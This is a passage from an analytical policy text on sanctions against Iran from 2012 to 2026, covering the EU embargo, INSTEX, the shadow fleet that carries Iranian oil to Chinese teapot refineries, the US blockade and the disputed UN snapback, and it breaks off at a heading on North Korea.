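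European governments also imposed sanctions. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian-based network banks use to send each other payment instructions, expelled 14 Iranian banks at the EU's request. An EU embargo on Iranian oil took full effect on 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2013), and the EU also banned insurance for oil shipments from Iran. About two fifths of the fall in Iran's exports came from the end of European purchases. Most of the rest came from countries that cut their purchases to qualify for an exception.

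Iran's economy shrank by roughly a fifth between 2011 and 2015, and the country could not use most of the money it held abroad. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate who wanted to negotiate. Hufbauer, writing in 2014, thought economic misery had contributed to the election and the talks. He still graded the sanctions a marginal failure, because Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions. He also thought the United States and the EU should have imposed the harshest measures in 2007 instead of spending years assembling a larger coalition.

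The interim agreement let Iran keep selling about 1.1 million barrels of oil a day while the talks continued. Some members of Congress wanted to add sanctions during the talks, but the Obama administration objected that new sanctions would break up the coalition and make Iran leave the negotiations (Congressional Research Service, 2015). In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Under those limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from a few months.

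The credit for this is hard to divide between consent and coercion. European governments chose their embargo together, while China, which opposed sanctions beyond those of the UN, cut its purchases under an American threat. Hufbauer's alternative of striking hard in 2007 would probably have had to do without the European embargo, since the EU had not yet agreed to one. The American banking laws did not exist then either.

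Many foreign banks stayed out of Iran after sanctions relief began in January 2016, even though the US Treasury encouraged them to do normal business there. They remembered the earlier fines, feared new US penalties, and still could not use the American financial system for Iranian transactions. The Obama administration considered licensing a way around this last restriction but decided against it. Iran recovered its oil sales but received less foreign banking than it had expected, so it had less to lose if the deal collapsed.

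### The United States alone, 2018–2023

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions by November. He wanted a new agreement that would also cover Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Every other party to the deal objected, including Britain, France and Germany, and the EU did not restore its own sanctions.

European companies left Iran anyway. Total gave up a project worth nearly $5 billion in South Pars, the field where it had defied Washington twenty years earlier. Daimler, Renault, Siemens and the shipping line Maersk suspended or limited their business. Tougher penalties partly explain the difference from 1998. Selling its American assets had protected Total from most of the original act's penalties, but Congress had since added a ban on any payment or credit between a punished firm and a US bank.

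Public institutions also yielded to American pressure. In July 2018, at American request, Germany's central bank stopped Iran from withdrawing $400 million in cash from a bank in Germany. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again late that year, this time to avoid American penalties and without a European decision.

The Trump administration restored the purchase-reduction exceptions in November 2018 for eight buyers, including China, India, Japan, Italy and Turkey. It ended them all in May 2019 because it now wanted to bring Iran's oil exports as close to zero as possible. It refused South Korea's request to keep importing a light oil that its petrochemical industry needed. India, which had been buying 620,000 barrels a day in May 2018, stopped completely, even though its stated policy was to follow Security Council resolutions and no UN resolution then restricted trade in Iranian oil.

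### The blocking statute and INSTEX

The EU responded by reviving its blocking statute, which covered the restored American sanctions from 7 August 2018. A European company then broke European law if it obeyed the sanctions and risked American penalties if it did not. Companies could usually avoid this conflict by giving a commercial reason for leaving Iran, because the statute forbids complying with the sanctions but does not oblige anyone to trade with Iran, and a company's motive is hard to prove. In January 2021 the European Commission announced that it would consider amending the statute to make it a stronger deterrent.

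European governments also tried to create a payment channel that the United States could not reach. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany registered a company called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX). They designed it to pair transactions so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. For instance, a European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European exporter of medicine, and a partner institution in Iran would arrange for the buyer of the medicine to pay the pistachio grower.

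Such a system can pay for European exports only if Europe also buys from Iran or lends it the difference. Europe had mainly bought oil, and those purchases ended in May 2019, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020) reports that European governments discussed lending Iran $15 billion against future oil deliveries. INSTEX concentrated on food, medicine and medical devices, which US sanctions already permitted.

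In March 2020 INSTEX completed its only transaction, a sale of blood treatment medicine worth about €500,000. At $70 a barrel, the EU was buying that much Iranian oil about every twenty minutes in May 2018. On 9 March 2023 the ten European governments that owned INSTEX voted to close it. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) accuses Iran of blocking every later proposal for political reasons, despite strong demand from European exporters. Iran's foreign ministry replied, according to the Financial Tribune, that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into the channel and had simply obeyed the United States.

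Both accounts may be accurate. Iran could have bought more medicine through INSTEX than it did. But the nuclear deal had promised Iran oil revenue and normal banking, and it may have feared that using a small humanitarian channel would let the Europeans claim they had kept their commitments. Either way, European governments never put large-scale trade through INSTEX, so it provides no evidence of whether they would have protected such trade from American penalties.

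### Compliance without loyalty

Supporters of secondary sanctions can point to oil figures showing that Iran's exports fell almost as much under American threats alone as they did when other governments supported the sanctions. Exports fell by 58 percent between 2011 and 2014–2016, when the UN and the EU backed the United States, and by 55 percent between May 2018 and December 2021, when neither did. The second figure is an estimate, because many tankers were hiding their movements by then, and China had increased its purchases again during 2021.

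Iran had answered the earlier pressure by negotiating, but this time it refused to discuss a broader agreement with the Trump administration, and in mid-2019 it began to exceed the limits of the existing one. By early 2022 it needed only about a month to produce enough uranium for a bomb. The lack of allied support was probably only part of the reason. The United States was also demanding more than before, and it had just abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping.

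The second fall also left the United States with less control over the oil that Iran still sold. In 2014–2016 about 60 percent of Iran's oil exports went openly to Japan, India, South Korea, Turkey and Taiwan, which paid into accounts that Iran could not freely use. After the exceptions ended, nearly all of the known sales went to China, Syria and buyers whose identity was unclear. A government whose companies comply out of fear of US penalties, unlike one that believes in the sanctions, has no reason to report or investigate smuggling once those companies are safe.

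A UN ban on arms trade with Iran expired in October 2020 because the Security Council would not extend it. By then, Trump had issued an order threatening to penalize anyone who sold Iran arms. The order could deter suppliers that had property or business in the United States, but it did not require other governments to stop shipments.

Critics also predict that US threats will lose force because other countries will learn to pay each other without dollars. Firms were adapting even before the waiver of May 1998, by which time Total had sold its American assets and Gazprom had given up its credit line. From 2011 India paid for part of its Iranian oil in rupees. Turkey's Halkbank reportedly helped Iran obtain gold, and in 2020 Venezuela reportedly paid for Iranian gasoline with gold. But rupees bought little outside India, gold is awkward to move, and some people involved in Halkbank's Iranian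 business pleaded guilty in American courts. In late 2018 even the Bank of Kunlun, which had already lost its American accounts, reportedly stopped Iran from changing its money into dollars and other hard currencies.

INSTEX is the strongest evidence against the prediction in its broad form. Ten European governments owned this payment channel outside the dollar, but their large companies still would not use it to restore trade with Iran, because trading with Iran in any currency exposed them to penalties on the rest of their business. The prediction holds up better for firms with little American business, which need only a route that works for Iranian trade. Secondary sanctions may therefore push the trade towards such firms. China's large state oil company, CNPC, withdrew from South Pars after 2018, perhaps to avoid American penalties. In July 2019 the United States sanctioned a much smaller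 Chinese company, Zhuhai Zhenrong, for buying Iranian oil.

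## Iran's oil trade with China and the ships that carry it, 2018–2026

American penalties had driven most large oil companies out of Iran by 2019 and left the trade to firms with little American business to lose. Most of Iran's new customers were private refineries in China's Shandong province, which traders call teapots. They have about a fifth of China's refining capacity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US blockade cuts Iran oil exports, squeezing Chinese crude buyers*, and by 2025 they were buying most of Iran's crude exports. China never agreed to stop buying this oil, and no UN resolution required it to, so the trade is sanctions busting rather than backsliding.

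### Profit and politics

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early divides the states that undercut sanctions into two groups. Some let their firms trade with the target because the trade is profitable. Others support the target for political reasons, with aid or with trade on generous terms, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. States imposing sanctions can stop the first group by making the trade unprofitable, but the second group has accepted a loss from the start.

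Early also found that the sender's allies were often among the target's busiest trading partners. Later statistical work on data for 1950–2006 narrows this finding. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. After the Cold War, countries with a United States defence pact exported about a third more to sanctioned states than countries without one did. Before 1992 there was no such effect, and these allies did not buy significantly more from sanctioned states in either period.

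In the same data, a target's trade with third countries after 1991 fell by slightly less than 1 percent for each additional year the sanctions lasted, which does not fit a simple account of sanctions eroding over time. This is an average over many targets, few of which had as much oil to sell as Iran.

The United Arab Emirates fits Early's commercial group well. It hosts American forces, and merchants in Dubai have long re-exported foreign goods to Iran. Malaysia also fits, although it buys little Iranian oil. Ships carrying the oil anchor off its coast, where they pay for fuel and other services. Malaysia's government recognises only UN sanctions.

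China is harder to classify because its role is both political and commercial. Its government rejects unilateral sanctions on principle, but its state-owned refiners have largely avoided buying directly from Iran since 2018, as AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reports. The small independent refiners known as teapots buy Iranian crude for its price. When crude from Iraq, Qatar and the Emirates became cheaper in the early summer of 2026, they bought 16 to 20.5 million barrels of it within weeks. Political supporters would have stayed with Iran, so the teapots are commercial buyers. Beijing's political contribution is to leave them alone, which does it little harm while its largest companies stay out of the trade.

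### One cargo, from Kharg Island to Shandong

Suppose a tanker loaded two million barrels of oil at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, in 2025. Large ships have to broadcast their identity and position by radio, so the crew had to hide the tanker's location by switching off its transponder or transmitting a false position, which is called spoofing. gCaptain's *Iranian Oil Transferred Between Tankers as US Widens Blockade* (2026) describes crews using both methods. On 17 November 2026 the tanker Olym pumped oil into a smaller ship, the Hao Fan, just south of Kharg. Both ships had turned off their transponders, and the Hao Fan was also sending signals that placed it off Oman.

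The tanker then sailed to an anchorage east of Singapore, off the Malaysian state of Johor, and transferred the oil to a second ship that had never been to Iran and, ideally, was not on any sanctions list. New documents described the cargo as Malaysian or as a blend from elsewhere. For several years China's customs statistics have shown hardly any Iranian crude and far more Malaysian crude than Malaysia produces.

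The refinery paid in yuan through a small Chinese bank that had no US accounts that Washington could close. Iran could most easily spend the yuan on Chinese goods. American law had once restricted Iran's oil money in a similar way, but under the yuan arrangement no American official could see the accounts.

Analysts call the ships that carry this oil a *shadow fleet*. They are mostly old, belong to shell companies, and change their names and flags when they attract attention. (Ships carrying North Korean coal use many of the same methods.) If the United States sanctions one of them, its owner can keep using it for the first part of the voyage, where nobody checks, and hire an unsanctioned ship for the last part.

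### What the discount buys

Chinese refiners took these risks because Iranian oil was cheap. In July 2026 Iran's main export grade, Iranian Light, sold for about $3 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. On two million barrels, that saved a refiner about $6 million, a large sum in a business with thin margins.

Iran could tolerate the same discount. The ship-tracking company Kpler estimates that China bought 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025. A $3-a-barrel discount on that volume would cost Iran about $1.5 billion a year, or 4 percent of the revenue if oil sells for $70 a barrel. Iran's real loss was bigger because it also had to pay for the extra ships, transfers and middlemen.

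Penalties on foreign firms help create the discount on Iranian oil, which works like the premium for defecting from a coalition. The penalties deter large refiners, and the small ones that remain can bargain harder because Iran has nobody else to sell to.

### How much oil, and how anyone knows

The table gives OPEC's yearly figures for Iran's crude exports up to 2024. The 2025 figure is calculated from Kpler's estimate of Chinese purchases and China's share of Iran's exports, which Kpler put above 80 percent. *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (Gornall, 2026) puts the share at roughly 90 percent. China's shares for 2018 and 2021 come from American estimates for one month of each year.

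| Year | Iran's crude exports, millions of barrels a day | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.9 | 29% (May) |
| 2019 | 0.7 | |
| 2020 | 0.4 | |
| 2021 | 0.8 | 55% (December) |
| 2022 | 0.9 | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | |
| 2024 | 1.6 | |
| 2025 | 1.6–1.7 | 80–90% |

All recent figures for Iran's oil sales to China are estimates, because neither country publishes reliable ones. Trackers combine ships' radio signals with satellite photographs. They judge how full a tanker is from how deep it sits in the water and work out where it went when its signal was missing.

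Estimates of Iran's oil exports differ partly because they count different things. AsiaOne gives three counts for the weeks after 14 June 2026, when Iran could export freely. Vortexa, a tracking company, estimated that Iran loaded 30 million barrels between 15 June and 6 July. Kpler, another tracking company, counted 34.5 million barrels of crude passing through the Strait of Hormuz between 14 June and 10 July. Both work out to about 1.3 or 1.4 million barrels a day. United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), an American advocacy group, counted 62 million barrels over nearly the same period, but it included refined products as well as crude, which probably explains only part of the difference.

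Even open trade is hard to measure in wartime. For the first 25 days of November 2026, Kpler estimated crude exports from the Middle East at 16.1 million barrels a day, while Vortexa estimated exports from seven Gulf states at 14.4 million, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026). The two firms may have counted different countries, but many ordinary tankers were also hiding their positions to avoid attack.

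Another difficulty is that Iranian oil can wait for months on anchored tankers, so China's imports may hold up long after Iran's exports have stopped. In August 2026, Iran's state-run Press TV claimed in *Iran's oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war* (2026) that sales to China had been largely steady all year. Kpler's import figures contradict this, though deliveries from anchored tankers were continuing.

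### Penalties on ships, refineries and terminals

At first the United States mainly sanctioned the ships. In March 2025 it sanctioned one of China's independent "teapot" refineries, Luqing Petrochemical, for the first time, then other refineries and the port terminals that received the oil. In October 2025 it sanctioned a terminal at Rizhao half-owned by a subsidiary of Sinopec, one of China's big state oil companies. Sinopec had a lot of foreign business to protect, and it redirected ships to other ports.

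The teapot refiners mostly kept buying Iranian oil. A source at one of them told Reuters, in the article The Jerusalem Post published, that refiners already sanctioned were still processing Iranian oil and that new sanctions would probably not deter purchases much. Kpler's monthly figures support this, with China's imports of Iranian oil never falling below 785,000 barrels a day from March 2023 to May 2026.

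Sanctions still reduce Iran's oil income. In 2025 it sold about two thirds as much crude a day as in May 2018, nearly all of it to China and at a discount. But daily sales had quadrupled since 2020, while the list of sanctioned ships and companies kept growing.

### War, a short deal and two blockades

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. UANI estimates that Iran's oil exports fell from an unusually high 2.2 million barrels a day that month to 1.1 million in March. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's oil exports. The blockade ended in June, when Washington and Tehran reached a draft understanding, according to MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026).

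That interim deal, announced on 14 June, also eased American sanctions. Iran quickly increased its exports, and the Strait of Hormuz reopened to general shipping late in the month. The truce broke down after new attacks by both sides, and the United States restored its sanctions in the second week of July. Iran sent out at least 10 million barrels in a single night, according to TankerTrackers.com, evidently because it expected the navy to return. The blockade resumed on 13 July (some accounts give 14 July).

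By 1 September Iran had gone about seven weeks without significant crude exports through the strait, for the first time on record, according to Gulf Times' *US blockade succeeds where sanctions failed as Iran oil exports stall* (2026). On 24 August Washington began a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast with sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and it widened the threat of secondary sanctions in shipping, aviation, gold, technology and digital assets. Hürriyet Daily News' *US widens Iran sanctions as Tehran threatens to halt Gulf oil flows* reports that Iran threatened in return to stop oil exports from the whole Gulf if other countries supported the campaign. *US imposes fresh sanctions on Iran's shadow fleet* (Gardner and Psaledakis, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned a further 17 vessels on 8 October. The Treasury described its targets as the remnants of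 the fleet.

The new penalties may have made it harder to sell the oil already at sea, but they cannot explain the halt in crude exports, which began six weeks before Economic Outcast.

Some Iranian fuel still gets past the blockade. FleetLeaks' *Sanctioned Iranian Tanker Evades US Blockade, Delivers LPG to China* (2026) cites a count by UANI that about nine small tankers of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), but no crude tankers, had done so by late October. One of them, the Sogl, loaded at the end of August, stopped for fuel at the anchorage off Malaysia and unloaded in China. On 18 November the US military announced that it might also stop ships that had received Iranian cargo at sea. The Hao Fan had taken on about 200,000 barrels the day before, but an adviser to UANI thought this was too little to pay for an export voyage.

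EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026) gives a larger estimate of the leakage, valuing these cargoes at about $1 billion over recent months. It lists trucks to Iraq, ships across the Caspian Sea and transfers between vessels in the Gulf, with reported buyers in the Emirates, China, Pakistan and India. The estimate deserves caution because the article gives no source for it. Even if it is right, Iran would have earned as much from about ten days of its 2025 sales to China at $70 a barrel.

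In early December the US Treasury announced that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August and had sold all its oil outside the blockade. But Ammon News' *By end of month, Iran will have no more oil revenue* quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as predicting on 5 December that the "last drops" outside the blockade would be gone by the end of the month.

Kpler's figures make the prediction plausible. Iranian crude in floating storage outside the blockade fell from 105 million barrels in mid-July to 80 million on 21 August, an average decline of about 640,000 barrels a day. At that rate, the rest would run out around 24 December.

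### Blockade or weak demand?

China was already buying less Iranian oil before the second blockade. Kpler estimated that these imports fell from 785,000 barrels a day in June to 556,000 in the first days of July, when Iran's tankers could still sail. The first blockade probably explains part of the fall, because oil takes weeks to reach China. Price also explains part of it. Once the strait reopened, Iraq and other Gulf exporters hurried to sell and offered discounts of $5 to $8 a barrel to the benchmark. Iran's sellers held out for a smaller discount of $2 to $3, and a trader told Reuters that Iranian oil was becoming the most expensive.

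Prices also help to separate the two causes. Weak demand and a supply cut both reduce sales, but weak demand lowers the price and a supply cut raises it. In early July refiners expected Iran's discount to widen to $4 or $5, which points to weak demand. By 21 August sellers were offering some Iranian cargoes at about $2 above the benchmark, after a $3 discount earlier that week. Imports so far that month had averaged 534,000 barrels a day, and falling volumes with a sudden premium are signs of a shortage.

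Both causes had therefore contributed to the fall that *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (Gnana, 2026) reported on 26 August. The blockade then accounted for more of the fall as the stored oil ran down. By September, according to Gornall, China was receiving about a third as much Iranian oil as in 2025.

Brooks (2026) makes a stronger claim for the blockade in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*. China imported about 10 million barrels of crude a day in October, down from 12 million before the war, and the 2 million drop matches what Iran used to export. Imports by Japan, South Korea and India, which had bought hardly any Iranian oil, were back at or above their earlier levels.

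The comparison with other Asian buyers is good evidence that something particular to China contributed to the shortfall. The exact match is less convincing, because it depends on a high starting figure for China's imports from Iran. If China normally bought 1.4 million barrels a day from Iran and still received a third of that in September, it had lost about 0.9 million, less than half of the shortfall. China may also have been drawing on its stockpiles instead of importing. These doubts don't apply to the blockade's effect on Iran, whose crude exports had practically stopped.

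### What force did that penalties had not

Unlike penalties, the blockade could work even if the buyer had no American business to lose or nobody knew who the buyer was. Nearly all of Iran's crude leaves by sea from a few terminals, and a warship can stop a tanker whatever its papers say, whoever owns it and however the buyer plans to pay. The shadow fleet's methods had all been designed to get past banks and investigators. Oil also suits a blockade unusually well because two million barrels are too bulky to smuggle across a border unseen.

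The blockade did not make anyone more willing to enforce sanctions. During the interim deal, when ships could move freely and sanctions were eased, Iran was soon loading oil at nearly its 2025 rate. The tankers and the anchorage were still available, although Chinese buyers had become choosier about price.

The blockade has also done harm. Since February the International Maritime Organization has confirmed at least 147 incidents of damage to ships in and around the strait, with 26 deaths, though these figures cover the war as a whole. In the United States the war has raised inflation, and the president's party suffered heavy losses in the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Iran to lose all oil revenue by end of year* (2026). Ratcliffe says President Trump is exercising "strategic patience". Brooks considers the blockade a success but thinks its effect has peaked,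 because Iran now expects relief when the new Congress meets in January. A blockade demands far more from the primary sender, even though it can work without the patience of secondary senders.

Chinese refiners have meanwhile found other suppliers. Gornall reports that they arranged to buy up to 20 million barrels for October and November, and that Iraq gained the most. If the blockade ends, Iran will probably have to offer a bigger discount to win them back, but it will not have to change Beijing's policy.

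## Iran: the disputed return of UN sanctions, 2025–2026

Five months before the war with Iran began, Britain, France and Germany tried to restore UN sanctions without the consent of Russia and China. The Security Council had lifted those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, included a procedure known as *snapback* for bringing them back.

### How snapback turned the veto round

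Lifting sanctions in return for promises is risky for a sender. If the target breaks its promises years later, the coalition that imposed the sanctions may no longer exist, and a single permanent member can veto a resolution to restore them. Snapback got round this by changing the question on which the Council votes. The resolution's text, in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out four steps:

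1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notice.
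4. If it does not pass, the six resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Sanctions relief would end unless the Council passed a resolution continuing it. Any permanent member could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, but none could use a veto to protect Iran. The state giving notice did not have to prove a violation or wait for the nuclear inspectors to find one. Unless the Council decided otherwise, only that state could stop the sanctions from returning, by reporting that the problem had been solved.

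To reassure companies, the drafters also exempted contracts signed before sanctions were restored, if those contracts were consistent with both the deal and the old sanctions. A contract for civilian trucks would probably have been exempt, but one for missile parts would not.

Snapback was a blunt threat because it restored all six resolutions however small the violation, and Iran had warned that it would stop honouring the deal if even some of them returned. Unless snapback happened first, Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025 and the Council would drop Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. Because of the 30-day wait, any government that wanted to use the procedure had to give notice by mid-September. Restored sanctions would have no expiry date, so the reverse veto would protect them.

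Russia and China accepted these terms in July 2015, when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, welcomed its "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. Ten years later, Russia argued that the Europeans had bypassed those filters.

### Two votes in September 2025

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, about three weeks before the last practical date. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had been unable to check its enriched uranium since. The stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

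The three governments offered to delay snapback if Iran accounted for this uranium, cooperated with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. Russia said the agreement covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones, and called it serious progress. France replied that Iran still would not take specific steps, such as disclosing where the uranium was.

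South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The resolution therefore failed without a veto. If the same nine members had proposed new sanctions through an ordinary resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

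A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to leave time for diplomacy. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). Some non-Western members also criticised the draft. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but objected that the draft contained no concrete steps with deadlines, and Guyana, which abstained, doubted that extra time would be enough.

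The 30 days ran out at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so official statements give both dates. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and put the sanctions committee's website and list back online, according to the United Nations. Russia insisted that there had been no snapback and that Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October.

### The legal dispute

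The dispute is about whether the notice of 28 August was valid. If it was, the sanctions returned in September and the October expiry never took effect. Otherwise, the UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently in October.

The European case rests on the wording of paragraph 11, which requires a notice from a participant that believes another has seriously failed to meet its commitments. Britain, France and Germany were participants, held that belief and gave notice. The Council then voted and did not continue the sanctions relief.

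Russia, China and Iran reply that the Europeans skipped the deal's own dispute procedure. According to Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran*, a complaint goes first to a joint commission of the participants for 15 days, then to their foreign ministers for another 15. An advisory board may then take 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission has 5 days to consider. A participant that is still dissatisfied may go to the Security Council only after these stages, which take up to 50 days in all. The Europeans had started the procedure in 2020, but the commission never met to consider the complaint and the later stages did not take place. They had also once told Iran that it could not reduce its own compliance before completing the procedure.

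The resolution's text fits the European reading better. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 says the Council intends to consider "any opinion" of the advisory board, which suggests that the board may not issue one. Russia's reading has some basis, because the deal is annexed to the resolution and treats a complaint to the Council as the last stage. Churkin's remark about filters suggests that Russia already held this interpretation before 2025.

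The other main objection is that the three European governments that gave the notice had broken the deal themselves. Under the *clean hands* doctrine, a party that has broken an agreement cannot use its provisions against others. The American exit in 2018 does not settle this, since the United States did not give the notice and the Europeans had stayed in the deal. They are accused of never delivering the economic benefits Iran had been promised. INSTEX, their payment channel, had completed only one sale. Russia adds that they pursued sanctions of their own after October 2023, when the deal's timetable called for further relief.

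France answered in June 2026 that European countries had done everything possible to keep their side of the deal, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Council meeting. France said Iran had persistently violated the deal since 2019, despite viable offers in 2021 and 2022 and seven rounds of talks with the three governments before the notice.

The clean hands doctrine is a weak argument in court. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on this ground, though it has left open whether the doctrine could affect a final judgment. He thinks the objection would be stronger as an appeal to reciprocity and good faith. Some lawyers reply that the deal was a political agreement that created no legal duties. He points out that the deal's preamble "commits" the parties to act in good faith, but political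 declarations often use the same word.

Iran's complaint is stronger on fairness than on law. It had lost most of the deal's economic benefits through no fault of its own, and Europe could not replace them. But that does not clearly remove the right that paragraph 11 gives each participant, and Iran had broken the deal's limits too. The Council usually interprets its own resolutions, but the governments that would have to agree on an interpretation are the ones in dispute.

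### A committee that two members do not recognise

The revived sanctions committee, which Resolution 1737 originally set up, follows the usual consensus rule, even for its meeting agendas. Russia and China, which say the committee no longer exists, can therefore stop it from adding a name to the sanctions list or dealing with a reported violation.

Some routine work has continued. In March 2026 the United States told the Council that the committee had received and approved requests for exemptions (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). Requests pass unless a member objects, and Russia and China had little reason to object to decisions that loosened the sanctions. But on 6 March they blocked the committee's quarterly report, which the United States described as purely factual. The United States argued that by objecting they had admitted the committee existed. Russia and China could answer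 that they were only stopping others from acting in its name.

The Council's majority could still hold public debates, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
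| 12 March 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 9 June 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

(The automatic transcript for March gives three abstentions, which would make 16 votes in a Council of 15. The Express Tribune (2026) gives two.)

Eleven Council members wanted to extend the panel, two more than had voted against sanctions relief a year earlier, so Russia and China did not defeat it by winning over other members. The comparison is imperfect because some of the elected members had changed in between. Somalia, however, moved away from the Western position, as it opposed the relief in 2025 but abstained on the panel in 2026.

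### The panel that never had any members

The Secretariat invited applications for the revived panel of experts and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but the Council could appoint them only by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The panel stayed empty for a year.

During that time the United States accused Russia of violating the restored sanctions. According to a VOA editorial, it said that Russia gave Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of Resolution 1929, and had repeatedly acquired Iranian ballistic missiles. A working panel could have asked both governments for documents, examined any recovered weapons and published its findings. Without one, other governments had to decide whether to believe the United States, which went to war with Iran a few weeks after the alleged helicopter delivery.

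On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). It was the first such referral in 20 years (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). After the previous referral, the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in 2006, with Russia and China voting in favor. This time Russia and China held that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

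The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The veto had no immediate effect on monitoring because the panel had no members. Russia and China could have let the extension pass and kept blocking appointments, but that would have meant accepting a resolution that treated the old sanctions as valid. They probably vetoed it partly to defend their legal position.

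Anadolu Agency reports that the United States then turned to appointing a chair for the committee and updating the committee's sanctions list. Neither step is easier, because Russia and China must agree to both. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel after Russia's veto in 2024.

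### What the restored sanctions can do

On 1 October 2026 Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every member state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The sanctions freeze certain Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals and trade in missile technology. If a government agrees that they are in force, its customs service can cite a UN obligation when it seizes missile parts bound for Iran. France told the Council in March that states from several regions had sent the committee exemption requests and notifications, which suggests that they were applying the rules. The IAEA also began to report on Iran's obligations under the restored resolutions.

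The legal basis could matter most in countries such as Malaysia, whose government recognises only UN sanctions. Such governments can no longer dismiss all sanctions on Iran as American policy, but they can cite the Russian and Chinese position as a reason to do nothing. Sedehi expects many states to do so.

The restored sanctions list is also essentially the one from before the deal, and the committee can add names only by consensus. An Iranian purchasing company that opened in 2020 is not on the list unless the committee agrees to add it, whereas the United States can sanction such a company under its own law within days.

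Snapback could restore the sanctions that Russia and China had once supported, but not their reasons for supporting them. According to the United States, Russia began buying Iranian drones in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. If so, an arms embargo that had once cost Russia some export sales would now cut it off from a wartime supplier.

The drafters could have protected the monitoring better, for example by letting the Secretary-General appoint the experts without the Council's approval and keeping the panel in place for as long as the sanctions lasted. Russia and China might not have accepted this in 2015, and the panel would still have depended on governments for much of its information. But it could have published evidence against the wishes of two permanent members.

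Snapback also made it easier for Russia and China to reject the sanctions openly. It took effect over the objections of these two permanent members of the Security Council, after a notice whose validity they disputed, which gave them a legal argument for refusing to comply at all. Governments that tired of the embargo on Iraq had no such argument, because they could not plausibly deny that the embargo was law.

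## North Korea: from unanimous sanctions to a monitoring team outside the UN

Russia and China voted for all ten sanctions resolutions that the Security Council passed on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Those resolutions have no expiry date, so the two countries do not have the argument they make about Iran, that the UN sanctions are no longer law. Russia has nevertheless fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and China hosts tens of thousands of North Korean labourers, although every country had to send such workers home by the end of 2019.

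### Ten resolutions and China's use of them

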